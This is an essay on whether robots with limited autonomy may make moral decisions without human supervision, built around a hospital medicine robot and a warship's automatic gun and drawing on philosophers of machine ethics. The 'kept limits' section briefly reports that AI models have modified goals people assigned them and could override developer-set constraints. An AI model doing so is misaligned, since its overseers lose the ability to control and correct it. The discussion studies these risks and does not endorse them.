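# Whether limited autonomy is enough for robots to make moral decisions without human supervision

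## The question and the ideas it rests on

Robots carry medicines through hospitals, clean floors, drive cars and defend warships. People set these robots' goals and limits. Within those limits, the robots choose their own actions, often with nobody supervising. This is limited autonomy, which falls well short of the complete autonomy of a free adult, who can also change their goals.

Even a robot with limited autonomy, if it works among people, will eventually have to choose between an action that would hurt somebody or override their refusal and one that would not. The question is whether limited autonomy is enough for the robot to make that choice without human supervision.

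Whether limited autonomy is "enough" depends on whether a robot is competent to make a decision and whether it should be allowed to. The philosopher James Moor separates these questions in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). A robot is competent if its decisions and its justifications for them compare well with those of good human decision-makers, but it may still be wrong to let it decide. In Moor's example, a robot could choose a person's next meal well, but she would still, with good reason, rather choose for herself. He also imagines a robot distributing aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort was so incompetent that a machine might do the job more fairly.

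### Two invented cases

A robot does the night medicine round on one hospital ward. The pharmacy sets the list of patients, drugs, doses and times, and the robot finds its way between the beds, checks each wristband and gives each dose. At two in the morning it reaches a woman recovering from surgery, for whom a doctor has prescribed a sedative. She is awake and says she does not want it. The robot calls the nurse, who is dealing with an emergency elsewhere, and nobody answers. The woman already has a line in her arm, so the robot could give her the drug anyway, or it could withhold it and keep calling. She may have thought about it and prefer a bad night to a foggy morning, or she may be confused after the anaesthetic and, without the sedative, try to climb out of bed and tear her stitches.

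In the other case, a warship is passing through a busy strait with a defensive gun in automatic mode. The gun's computer tracks approaching objects by radar and camera, and it can fire on anything it classifies as an attack. A small boat turns out of the traffic and heads for the ship at speed, and nobody on board answers the radio. If the boat carries explosives, the gun has a few seconds to stop it, which is too little time for an officer to assess the situation and intervene. The boat may equally carry a fishing crew with jammed steering.

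Neither robot has malfunctioned or exceeded its limits. The pharmacy's list includes the sedative, and the gun's settings allow it to fire. But the woman on the ward has said what she wants, and a nurse might arrive if the robot waits ten minutes. The people in the boat have told the ship nothing, and if the gun waits ten minutes, that amounts to not firing.

### Robots, decisions and the people they affect

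A robot, in the ordinary sense, is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects among actions and carries them out physically. This definition covers both the ward and the ship. Some writers use the word more broadly. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach uses "(ro)bots", a term he coined with the philosopher Colin Allen, for both physical robots and software agents in computer networks. The reviewer of their book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this could mislead, because robots in the ordinary sense act locally and so allow clearer judgments about responsibility than a large distributed system such as a power network does.

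A robot decides when it could take several actions and its processing of information about the situation determines which one it takes. This does not imply that the robot has a mind. Moor borrows the idea of the intentional stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people often predict a complicated system most easily by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, saying that a word processor "believes" a word is misspelt helps people predict what it will do, whether or not it believes anything, and "decides" can be used of a robot in the same way.

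A decision is morally significant when the available actions differ in whether they harm, wrong, benefit or respect someone. Whether to inject a drug into someone who has refused it is plainly such a decision, while whether to pass a bed on the left or the right usually is not. The significance comes from what is at stake, even if the machine detects none of it. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, call the driverless trains of their day ethically oblivious, yet if a train were out of control with people on both branches of the track, its route would still determine who died. They also describe how Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer classed the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. Little was at stake there, but much more would be if an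 automated medical system denied somebody a life-saving operation, even if its processing were no more sophisticated.

The woman on the ward and the people in the boat are moral patients, meaning beings that others can wrong and whose interests therefore count when others decide. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a moral patient. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, Torrance makes much the same distinction between moral "consumers" and moral "producers", and asks whether a robot would need a mind to be either.

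Allen and colleagues note that many philosophers take moral agency to require a sentient being with free will, and they admit to disagreeing among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind at all. Making a morally significant decision requires only several available actions, someone whom they affect differently, and a process that selects one of them. The ward robot meets these conditions even if it is not conscious. Wallach (2010) draws a comparison with artificial chess players, which can win tournaments though they never get credit for it. The comparison supports the claim that a machine can perform a task without deserving credit for it, but does not show that moral decisions are like chess moves, whose quality can be judged by who wins.

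A machine can likewise cause harm without being to blame for it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA, says that the machines in such systems cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes". On this view, the ship's gun commits no crime even if it fires on a fishing crew and kills them. Allen and colleagues point out that nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, though its designers may be at fault. A complex machine that causes harm in ignorance may be just as blameless, but that does little to protect the people it might harm.

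Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, would object to some of this vocabulary, since he argues that the "weaker" ethical agents, including machines, are not agents at all. He may be right about the word "agent", but the robot's processing will still determine whether the woman is given the sedative.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Moor distinguishes four kinds of "ethical machine". The weakest is the *ethical impact agent*, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts as one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) re-examines Moor's scheme against the European Union's AI Act. Czyszczoń observes that moral evaluation of an ethical impact agent concerns the foreseeable consequences for people, not any mental state of the machine.

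An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's example is a cash machine, which checks the available funds, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. It does this through what he calls designed reflexes, without any representation of theft or honesty. The word "ethical" does not imply approval in these first two categories. A computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit *unethical* agent.

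An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethical information about a variety of situations and uses it to determine what to do. When principles conflict, it can work out a reasonable resolution. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act: a robot may not injure a human being or through inaction allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Moor does not recommend these laws, since a robot that applied the ban on allowing harm thoroughly might roam the world preventing accidents, or keep interfering with its owner's plans because they carried some risk. He values the example because the principles are part of the robot's own reasoning, so that it acts *from* them and not merely in accordance with them.

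A *full ethical agent* can also make ethical judgments about a wide variety of situations, and it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). A normal adult human is an example. Of the four kinds, only this one is clearly a moral agent, a being that others can hold responsible.

The ward robot could be an impact, implicit or explicit agent, depending on how its makers build it. If it only works through the pharmacy's list, it is an impact agent. If its makers add a mechanism that locks the syringe whenever the microphone picks up the word "no", it is an implicit agent, but the syringe will also lock when the woman says "no problem". An explicit agent would represent her refusal, the chance that she is confused and the risk to her stitches, and use those representations to choose its action.

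The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is the hardest to draw. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that in some cases the difference may be only one of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object more fundamentally that Moor's distinction depends on how a machine reasons, which regulators cannot inspect in modern systems because they are too complex and opaque. They instead judge a machine from the outside, calling it explicitly ethical when the theory that best predicts its behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical and nobody can guarantee that the machine will always take one of them.

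Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. The cleaner is an implicit agent if its maker can prove that it will never push the child down the stairs. A push would then show a defect, as an electric shock from a toaster does. If the maker can show only that the cleaner predicts such consequences and generally avoids them, the cleaner is an explicit agent, and a push would count as a bad decision unless there were a good excuse.

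Under this test, a robot that represented a patient's refusal and gave it due weight with perfect reliability would awkwardly count as merely implicit, because its makers could guarantee what it would do. In deciding whether to leave a choice to a robot, it matters whether the effect on people is part of how the robot selects its action, and Moor's distinction tracks that. The drawback of his distinction, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues identify, is that an outside observer may be unable to tell which kind of machine a robot is.

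### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen use two scales instead of Moor's four categories. An article about Wallach's work in the magazine Yale Scientific explains *autonomy* as what a technology has the power to do and *ethical sensitivity* as what inputs it can use to make decisions. A thermostat, for instance, responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace by itself. The morally relevant inputs are those that bear on how people fare and what others owe them.

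A hammer has neither autonomy nor ethical sensitivity. A child lock on a medicine cabinet has almost none of either, because it initiates nothing and cannot distinguish a child from an adult with weak hands, although its design reflects a concern for children. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy, because it can fly an aircraft for long stretches, but very little ethical sensitivity, because it processes altitude, heading and speed. The ship's gun is similar. A medical-ethics adviser is sensitive to much that matters morally but has very little autonomy. Such a program takes in facts about a patient's situation, such as whether she understands the treatment she is refusing, and compares the duties that bear on the case. The only action it can take is to display a recommendation to the doctor.

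A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have settled the moral questions in advance, so that the moral significance of its actions lies entirely with the people who design and use it. It has *functional morality* when it assesses moral considerations itself and responds to them. Wallach argues in *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009) that a machine can be operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will encounter. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it will need to process a range of moral considerations when choosing what to do.

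The term "functional morality" is sometimes used more loosely. Wallach and Allen credit even the autopilot with some, despite its low sensitivity to moral considerations, whereas Moor's scheme would class it as an implicit ethical agent. In the strict sense, the autopilot has no functional morality, because it makes no moral assessments.

One of Yale Scientific's examples of operational morality, a robot carer whose elderly patient refuses medication, closely resembles the ward robot. The designers can anticipate a refusal and program a response. They may not have anticipated a case where the patient might be confused, skipping the drug carries its own risk, and the nurse does not answer. More care from designers alone would not solve this. Allen and colleagues point out that different teams and companies build the components of a modern system, so perhaps no single person or group fully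 understands how the whole system will respond to new inputs.

Once a robot's behavior goes beyond what its designers can foresee, it needs functional morality but does not automatically have it. A robot can be unpredictable and still process no morally relevant information. Yale Scientific reports that Wallach himself asks how a system would recognize that it was in a morally significant situation, or which of the available facts were relevant.

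### Three answers

People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about what to let the robots on the ward and the ship do. One answer is that good engineering is enough, so a robot may make morally significant decisions alone if its designers have chosen its task, limits and safeguards well, whether or not it represents anything moral. Another is that the robot needs moral considerations of its own, which means that its decision procedure must represent how its actions affect people, and these representations must be able to change what it does. The most restrictive answer is that only a full moral agent may make these decisions, so they belong to humans as long as no robot is one.

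## Complete autonomy and limited autonomy

The robots on the ward and the ship are autonomous in the roboticist's sense because they work without an operator. Hospital staff use "autonomy" to mean a patient's right to decide what happens to her body. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* notes this difference between robot ethics and medical ethics. On the ward, the robot, acting without an operator, could override the woman's right to decide.

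### Complete autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". For Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of the word's modern use in ethics, an autonomous choice needs a rational basis, so an autonomous being cannot simply do whatever it likes. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) illustrates this with a child who answers that two plus two is five and boasts that this was his autonomous choice, when he has only misunderstood addition. Kantians also hold that the validity of a reason cannot depend on who has it. Somebody who lies because it is convenient must therefore accept that convenience would justify the same lie from anyone else. Kantians call this self-legislation, because in choosing for herself she makes a law for everyone.

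In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler starts from the superintelligent machines that people fear will develop their own goals and turn against humanity. He argues that such a machine would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. It would need pro-attitudes (the values, desires and beliefs that make somebody favour one thing over another) and the ability to adopt new ones. Wheeler leaves open what would make a life-plan the machine's own, and whether the machine would have to be conscious to have one.

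People revise their life-plans. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable with the work, goes through an identity crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone can imagine the same story about a robot, for instance one that got bored with its factory job and now does maths.

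*Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) quotes Brad Templeton's quicker test, that a robot will be truly autonomous the day someone tells it to go to work and it goes to the beach instead. Disobedience alone would not satisfy Wheeler, though, because a robot with a faulty map could also end up at the beach.

On Wheeler's account, a contract killer who has thought hard about his career and endorses it can be autonomous, because he has a life-plan and may revise it as he learns. A Kantian would deny that he is autonomous, because he could not accept his own reasons as a law for everyone. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds of theory procedural and substantive. Procedural theories require only that a person act on desires she wants to have, whereas substantive theories also require her values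 to be the right ones. Critics of procedural theories object that they ignore what the values are, and critics of substantive theories ask who decides which values are right.

On both accounts, complete autonomy is the ability to set and revise one's own ends and to act on reasons one accepts as one's own. This definition leaves open whether a completely autonomous agent must also be moral, which Hooker and Kim try to prove. The ward robot lacks complete autonomy because it cannot decide to give up night rounds for something it considers more worthwhile.

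### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Many degrees of autonomy lie between a hammer and a free adult. Wheeler describes them using the philosopher Margaret Boden's analysis, which distinguishes three aspects of an agent's control over its own behaviour.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on how far its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct it. For example, two identical delivery robots that can learn might go to different hospitals. After a year, they may respond differently to a blocked corridor because one has learnt that the lifts in its hospital are slow.

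Another aspect of autonomy is how far the agent generates those mechanisms itself rather than having a designer impose them. Boden is thinking of self-organising systems. Wheeler's example is a computer simulation by Craig Reynolds in which each virtual bird followed three rules: keep some distance from nearby birds, stay fairly close to them, and roughly match their speed. The birds formed flocks that held together around obstacles, although none of the rules was about flocks.

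The last is how far the agent can reflect on its mechanisms and selectively change them. A nurse does this when she notices that she spends less time with quiet patients and decides to change her habits.

Boden treats these as three scales, and an agent that scores higher on them has more autonomy. But an agent can score high on the first two without coming any closer to governing itself. Wheeler points out that slime moulds organise themselves too. A ward robot could learn every corridor in the hospital and develop its own way of moving through a crowd, but the pharmacy would still decide the purpose of its trips. Wheeler concludes that Boden's scales hint at a life-plan but do not supply one.

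He thinks engineers might eventually close this gap. Some neuroscientists believe that people take on new values by a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the brain holds an attitude with a certain strength and adjusts that strength as evidence comes in. Computers already do Bayesian inference, but it is less clear what would count as evidence for a value, rather than evidence about how to achieve something one already values. A robot can learn from experience that patients sleep better after a sedative, but it would need something more to learn that it ought to care about their sleep.

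### Limited autonomy and its five limits

Wheeler also describes a milder kind of autonomy, in which people cede significant control to a system within its domain of operation. His examples include cars, weapons, financial software and medical assistants. A system with this limited autonomy selects and carries out actions without human input at the time, but it works toward goals and within limits that others have set. People cannot easily keep the control they cede and still get the benefits, because a car that had to ask a human before it classified each object would hardly be self-driving.

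Adewumi and colleagues borrow a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the first level achieves objectives that others set, at the second it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. Limited autonomy covers the first two levels. They call a system "fully autonomous" only if it develops its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. A system can meet one of these conditions without the other. The ship's gun has no objectives of its own, but nobody can oversee it in the critical seconds.

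"Limited" can therefore mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, Rieder, Hutler and Mathews call present-day robots semi-autonomous because their ability to choose and act is limited "across a number of dimensions". For a robot that acts unsupervised, five limits matter most: who sets its goal, which situations it may act in, which actions it may take, how long it may act, and whether a human can undo what it does. The two invented cases compare as follows.

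| Limit | Ward robot | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The pharmacy, through its list | The navy and the ship's officers |
| Which situations | The listed patients on one ward | Any approaching object that the computer classifies as an attack |
| Which actions | Move, check wristbands, call the nurse, give or withhold a dose | Track and fire |
| For how long | One night round | Until the crew switch off automatic mode |
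| Whether a human can revoke the action | A nurse at the bedside could stop the injection, but nobody could take the drug back out | Nobody has time to stop the shot, and nobody can recall it |

A robot can have a very narrow domain and still have no limit on the gravity of what it may do there. The gun has a narrower range of tasks than the ward robot, since it has one purpose and, apart from tracking, can do only one thing. But that thing is to kill people, which nobody can undo. Etzioni and Etzioni cite the military ethicist George Lucas, who compares the Roomba vacuum cleaner with the Patriot missile. Although the missile can do far more harm, both carry out missions and adapt to unforeseen circumstances with minimal human oversight, and neither can abort its mission on moral grounds.

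The time limit matters partly because instructions can go out of date. The pharmacy may have made up its list at six in the evening, when the woman had raised no objection to a sedative. By two in the morning, the robot is acting on an eight-hour-old judgment that nobody has checked against what she now wants. The officers in charge of the gun made their judgment when they switched on automatic mode, perhaps before the ship entered the strait and met the fishing boats there.

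Tighter limits also do not always make a robot safer. Wheeler recounts how an Uber test car, driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver aboard, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but it could not do so because the engineers had disabled emergency braking, worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

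Rieder and colleagues compare semi-autonomous machines with "natural" semi-autonomous agents: animals, children and adults with diminished capacities. They conclude that designers should give such machines principles and restrictions that protect human interests, but that this is permissible only as long as nobody aims to build machines with human-level autonomy. The comparison with children helps explain this condition. Parents restrict a child partly for her own sake and owe her more freedom as she grows up, whereas nobody owes the ward robot more freedom.

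### How little the word can require

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John Sullins contrasts autonomous robots with telerobots, which a human operates from a distance, as in remote surgery. He sets three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent, including autonomy. To be autonomous, the robot must not be under the direct control of anyone else. Sullins uses the word as engineers do, and he doubts that even humans have a more radical kind of autonomy. He accepts that bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in his sense.

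Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose work Sullins builds on, require even less. For them, a system is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, as an alarm clock does. An agent must also respond to stimuli and be able to adapt its responses, so an alarm clock is not an agent. They deliberately leave out free will and mental states so that they can discuss what artificial agents do without first settling what minds are. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* concludes that an artificial agent could be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. Others cannot hold this kind of "moral agent" responsible, so it falls well short of Moor's full ethical agent.

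These definitions are harmless as long as readers remember how little they require. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* criticises robotics for using "autonomous" weakly and in several senses, whereas ethics and law have kept the idea of making one's own laws. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made the same distinction in a comment on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*. He wants machines that act independently, which he says "is not the same as autonomously", and that do, or at least mimic, what a wise or virtuous person would do. Unlike a virtuous person, such a machine would not have to regret the duties it could not fulfil. Allen replied that even if Dancy were right that nobody should try for full moral agency, ruling out something more limited would require a much more detailed case about the risks.

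Researchers also disagree about what "independent" means. Hooker and Kim use it for the weaker property, freedom from human control, and reserve "autonomous" for agents that act on coherent reasons. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, do almost the reverse. They call a robot autonomous if it can operate without external intervention, and both autonomous and independent if it makes all its decisions that way.

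### "It is not truly autonomous, so it raises no moral question"

A manufacturer could defend the ward robot by saying that it has no will of its own and only does what the hospital tells it, so any moral questions concern the hospital.

Etzioni and Etzioni offer the best support for this defence, arguing that the word "autonomous" is misleading when applied to machines because in liberal democracies it suggests liberty, self-government and individual rights. Overriding an autonomous person is serious, and rewiring her brain would be horrifying, but a car is an unfeeling tool that isn't wronged when someone overrides its choices or reprograms it. Even a weapon that selects its own targets, on a mission that nobody can abort, is "free" to do so only because a human programmed it that way. *Ethical content in artificial intelligence systems* also says that people mistake machine autonomy for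 freedom or free will.

They are right about what people owe to the machine, such as whether anyone may reprogram it, but the woman on the ward is asking the robot not to inject her. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* starts from the position of potential victims like her and argues that, other things being equal, a machine ought to respect their autonomy and dignity just as a human ought to. In its example, an automatic trolley could kill people on either of two tracks, and what it ought to do does not depend on whether anyone could hold it responsible. One possible difference is that a human need not sacrifice herself to save others, whereas a machine presumably has no right to preserve itself.

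Setting a robot's goal leaves the means open, which weakens the manufacturer's possible reply that the demands still fall on the hospital because it set the goal. Etzioni and Etzioni quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says that a robot with the goal of making a good dinner may cook a steak or invent a new dish, but cannot decide to murder its owner. Hooker and Kim also imagine a robot making dinner, but theirs puts the owner's cat in the microwave. Domingos is right that the robot cannot adopt killing as a new goal, but it can still kill the cat as a means to making dinner if nobody has told it not to cook cats. The ward robot also has to choose its means, because the pharmacy's list does not specify whether to inject a woman who refuses or to keep calling the nurse.

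Etzioni and Etzioni think that law and the owner's preferences can answer most of the moral questions that limited machines raise, without teaching machines ethics. They concede that machines will have to be able to make moral decisions if they have minds, replace humans and truly act on their own, and if people are out of the loop, as with killing machines that nobody can recall or retarget after launch. But a weapon does not need a mind to be beyond recall, and by their own account even a weapon like that has only limited autonomy. Their example depends on whether anybody can still revoke the action, which is one of the five limits, and not on whether the weapon chose its own ends.

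The word "autonomy" may well mislead, but the moral question remains if a more modest word replaces it. Calling the ward robot "semi-autonomous" or "automatic" would not change how its actions could affect the woman with a line in her arm.

### "It is autonomous, so it can bear responsibility"

The opposite mistake would suit a manufacturer that wanted to blame its robot. People hold autonomous adults responsible for what they do, so if the robot is autonomous, it seems to follow that people can hold it responsible too.

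The meaning of "autonomy" changes between the start and end of this argument. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that when engineers call a robot autonomous, they mean that it can perceive its surroundings, learn and act without an external controller. Responsibility requires more, such as the capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. Even Sullins, who is unusually willing to call robots moral agents, does not think autonomy is sufficient. He also requires that people can explain the robot's behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and that the behaviour makes sense only if the robot has a responsibility to someone else. He expects robots to be partly able to make moral decisions, for instance in police work and war, long before they are the moral equals of humans. He suggests treating such robots like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the people who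 own and operate them.

Alaieri and Vellino argue that a robot that learns its rules from experience bears more of the responsibility for its mistakes. They discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from Twitter users, some of whom soon coaxed it into making racist remarks. Many people blamed Tay, although Microsoft accepted some responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. But Alaieri and Vellino also say that Tay is blameless because it never intended to offend. In Boden's terms, experience strongly influenced Tay's behaviour, but Tay could not reflect on what its users were teaching it, so being unpredictable did not make it self-governing.

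Hakli and Mäkelä go further and argue that a robot might not be responsible even if engineers gave it consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things more than her work. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and would approve of her new life if she reflected on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how Beth came to have her values.

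A robot's values have a history more like Beth's. Even a robot that learns needs an objective before it can learn or do anything. This could be a reward function, which scores outcomes so that the robot can aim for higher scores. Its designers choose this objective and the robot cannot get rid of it, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot does not hold it autonomously.

An obvious objection is that people do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence is what matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. This reply is not very convincing as it stands, because they also say that the influence need not come from an agent. Evolution gave people a fear of pain that they did not choose and that most of them cannot shed. The mercenary's story suggests a better reply, that people can shed much of what others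 put into them. But then a robot that could do the same might also be responsible, however it was made.

However this dispute is resolved, a robot with limited autonomy cannot replace the goal others gave it with one of its own, so it lacks the ability that allowed the mercenary to change their life. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* adds that, in practice, it is hard to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean.

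### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

If limited autonomy leaves a robot able to harm people but unable to answer for it, complete autonomy might be safer. Hooker and Kim argue for something like this. They think people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence, and that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically.

Their argument begins with the difference between an action and mere behaviour. A mosquito's bite can be explained by chemistry and biology, but not by the mosquito's deliberation. A hiccup is also mere behaviour. When somebody holds her breath to stop the hiccups, however, her reasons explain what she does, as well as her nerves and muscles. Behaviour counts as autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it. Those reasons do not have to be good, but they must be coherent to explain the action.

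Ethical obligations follow from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent. Since reasons apply to everyone alike, an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with the assumption that everyone who has them acts the same way. Hooker and Kim call this the generalization principle. Suppose that a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on routine trips to save time. If all ambulances did this, drivers would ignore sirens, and the siren would save no time. The ambulance's reason is therefore incoherent and cannot explain the action. The principle does allow some lies. The people who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding wanted to avoid giving the family away. Their lie would have served that purpose even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

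Hooker and Kim derive a duty to respect other agents' autonomy in a similar way. They argue that an agent that interferes with someone's plans for certain reasons must accept that others could interfere with its own plans for the same reasons, so it decides not to do what it decides to do. Some interference is acceptable because plans have conditions. For example, a robot may pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she has not seen, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming.

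They apply this to a nursing-home robot instructed to tell the nurses when a patient refuses her medication. The patient wants to keep her refusal secret. Telling the nurses does not violate her autonomy, because her wish for secrecy is not a plan of action. But suppose she will become disoriented without the drug, the nurses confine disoriented patients to the building, and she has a coherent reason to go out despite the risk. Then telling the nurses would interfere with her plan to go out, unless she had agreed to the policy when she moved in.

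On the hospital ward, the principle forbids the robot to inject the woman with the sedative if she plans to stay awake and have a clear head in the morning. If she plans to go without it only as long as she is in no danger of tearing her stitches, her case begins to resemble the pedestrian's. The robot would have to find out which plan she had, and she might be too confused to tell it.

If Hooker and Kim are right, limited autonomy looks more worrying than complete autonomy. An independent machine that does not act on coherent reasons can harm people, and nothing inside it rules that out. They note that laws can require manufacturers to program a code of ethics into such machines, but that the machines can ignore the code to the extent that they are independent. In the meantime, Hooker and Kim would apply ethical principles to the designer. They do not claim that anyone can or should build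 truly autonomous machines, and they expect it would be extremely difficult.

The most important objection to the argument is that reasons can explain an action without justifying it. If a thief steals a phone because he wants one and has no money, everyone understands why he did it, even though his reason could not serve as a law for everyone. If his theft were not an action, it would be more like a hiccup, and it would be hard to see why anyone should blame him. Hooker and Kim also assume, without fully arguing for it, that reasons and physical causes give two separate explanations of the same behaviour.

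Even if the argument succeeds, it reduces the danger less than the paper's title suggests. It implies that a machine that kills people for incoherent reasons was never truly autonomous, but such a machine would be just as dangerous to the people in the boat. To make sure a machine was truly autonomous in this sense, engineers would have to make sure it was ethical.

Wheeler's kind of autonomy, the ability to choose one's own ends, does not in itself protect against harm. A gun with its own ends could refuse to fire on a fishing boat, but it could also refuse to stop firing. Wheeler speculates that full autonomy might ease worries about the milder kind, because a machine that knew how its actions affect sentient beings and could reflect on this would be less likely to harm them unknowingly. He thinks this would be even truer if the machine could form and revise its own life-plan, but he adds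 that the plan must come from understanding and empathy for humankind, not from psychopathic tendencies.

The useful part of both proposals may not require complete autonomy. Hooker and Kim think engineers might achieve their "true autonomy" only in limited domains such as driving or household chores, where the machine would presumably still be working for someone else. Their machine is safer because it checks how acting on its reasons would affect other people. Wheeler's is safer because it reflects on the consequences for sentient beings. A robot could conceivably do either while pursuing a goal that the pharmacy had set.

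### Assigned limits and kept limits

The five limits so far are assigned limits, meaning that they describe what people have told a robot to do. A kept limit is one that the system actually stays within. The difference is easy to miss when the limit is physical. If the gun's mount has a steel stop that keeps it from pointing at the ship's own bridge, the gun will stay within that limit whatever its computer does.

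Limits in software are less dependable, particularly if the system learns. Etzioni and Etzioni describe a car that is instructed to obey the speed limit but learns to speed by observing other cars. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that a system with complete freedom to write and run its own code could override human control even where its developers have defined constraints. Adewumi and colleagues point out that researchers have already observed AI models modifying the goals that people had given them. These models were not robots, but the goals they modified were assigned limits.

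A robot can also break a limit while following its instructions as well as it can. Wheeler describes an image classifier that had learnt to recognise cars, but no longer recognised them in some pictures after researchers changed a few pixels too slightly for a human to see. The officers on the ship may have limited the gun to firing on attackers, but in practice it is limited to firing on whatever its computer classifies as an attacker. If the computer mistakes the fishing boat for an attacker, the gun can fire on it without registering a violation.

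The ward robot has the same problem with refusals. The hospital can forbid it to inject anyone who refuses, but the robot can follow that rule only when it recognises a refusal, and a patient may refuse just by turning her face to the wall.

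## What human supervision does, and who answers when there is none

A person watching a robot can sometimes see what it misses. If a patient turned her face to the wall, a nurse at the bedside would know that she was refusing and could stop the injection. But the nurse on the invented ward is dealing with an emergency, and the officers on the ship have only seconds. The robot must get what they would have contributed from somewhere else or act without it.

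### Before, during and after the act

Before a robot acts, people design it, test it and authorise it for a particular job. While it acts, they may approve each action (a human "in the loop") or watch and keep a veto (a human "on the loop"). Afterwards, they read the robot's logs, investigate complaints and change its instructions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) relates these stages to the automation theorist Sheridan's account of the supervisor's job. Sheridan's supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. On the ward, the pharmacist plans the round, a technician loads the list, the nurse monitors and intervenes, and the hospital learns from the records. The more a machine does by itself, the less people can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation.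 Monitoring is also the hardest of the five functions to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to odd readings.

Baum and colleagues want to move much of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is a software agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every message, but if she only reviewed overall patterns, she might discover too late that a series of reasonable-looking refusals had cut a student off from supervision. Baum and colleagues propose that she specify in advance the agent's purposes, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then compares what it did with these instructions and revises them.

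When people say that a robot acts "without supervision", they normally mean that nobody supervises it while it acts. Somebody designed, tested and authorised the ward robot, and somebody will read its log in the morning. People disagree about whether this work before and after the act can make up for the nurse's absence at two o'clock.

Human supervision can only partly help a robot on the ward. Telling the robot to call the nurse when a patient refuses is the kind of hand-over that Baum and colleagues recommend, but it fails if nobody answers. A review in the morning can only improve the rule for the next patient.

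### What a supervisor contributes

A supervisor needs time to act, information about what the machine is doing and to whom, the competence to judge it, and the power to stop it. The ship's officers lack only time. The nurse is competent and could stop the injection by hand, but doesn't know it is about to happen. A porter walking past the bed would see it happening, but might not know whether it mattered or might not be allowed to touch the robot.

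Having a person present is not enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Such an operator causes something to happen but has neither the information nor the options to influence what matters morally.

A supervisor who meets all four conditions can do three jobs. The first is to catch errors, such as a misread wristband. The second is to supply moral judgement. Even if the robot is working perfectly, the nurse may see that this woman should not get what is on the list tonight. The third is to answer for the outcome to the patient, to her family or in court.

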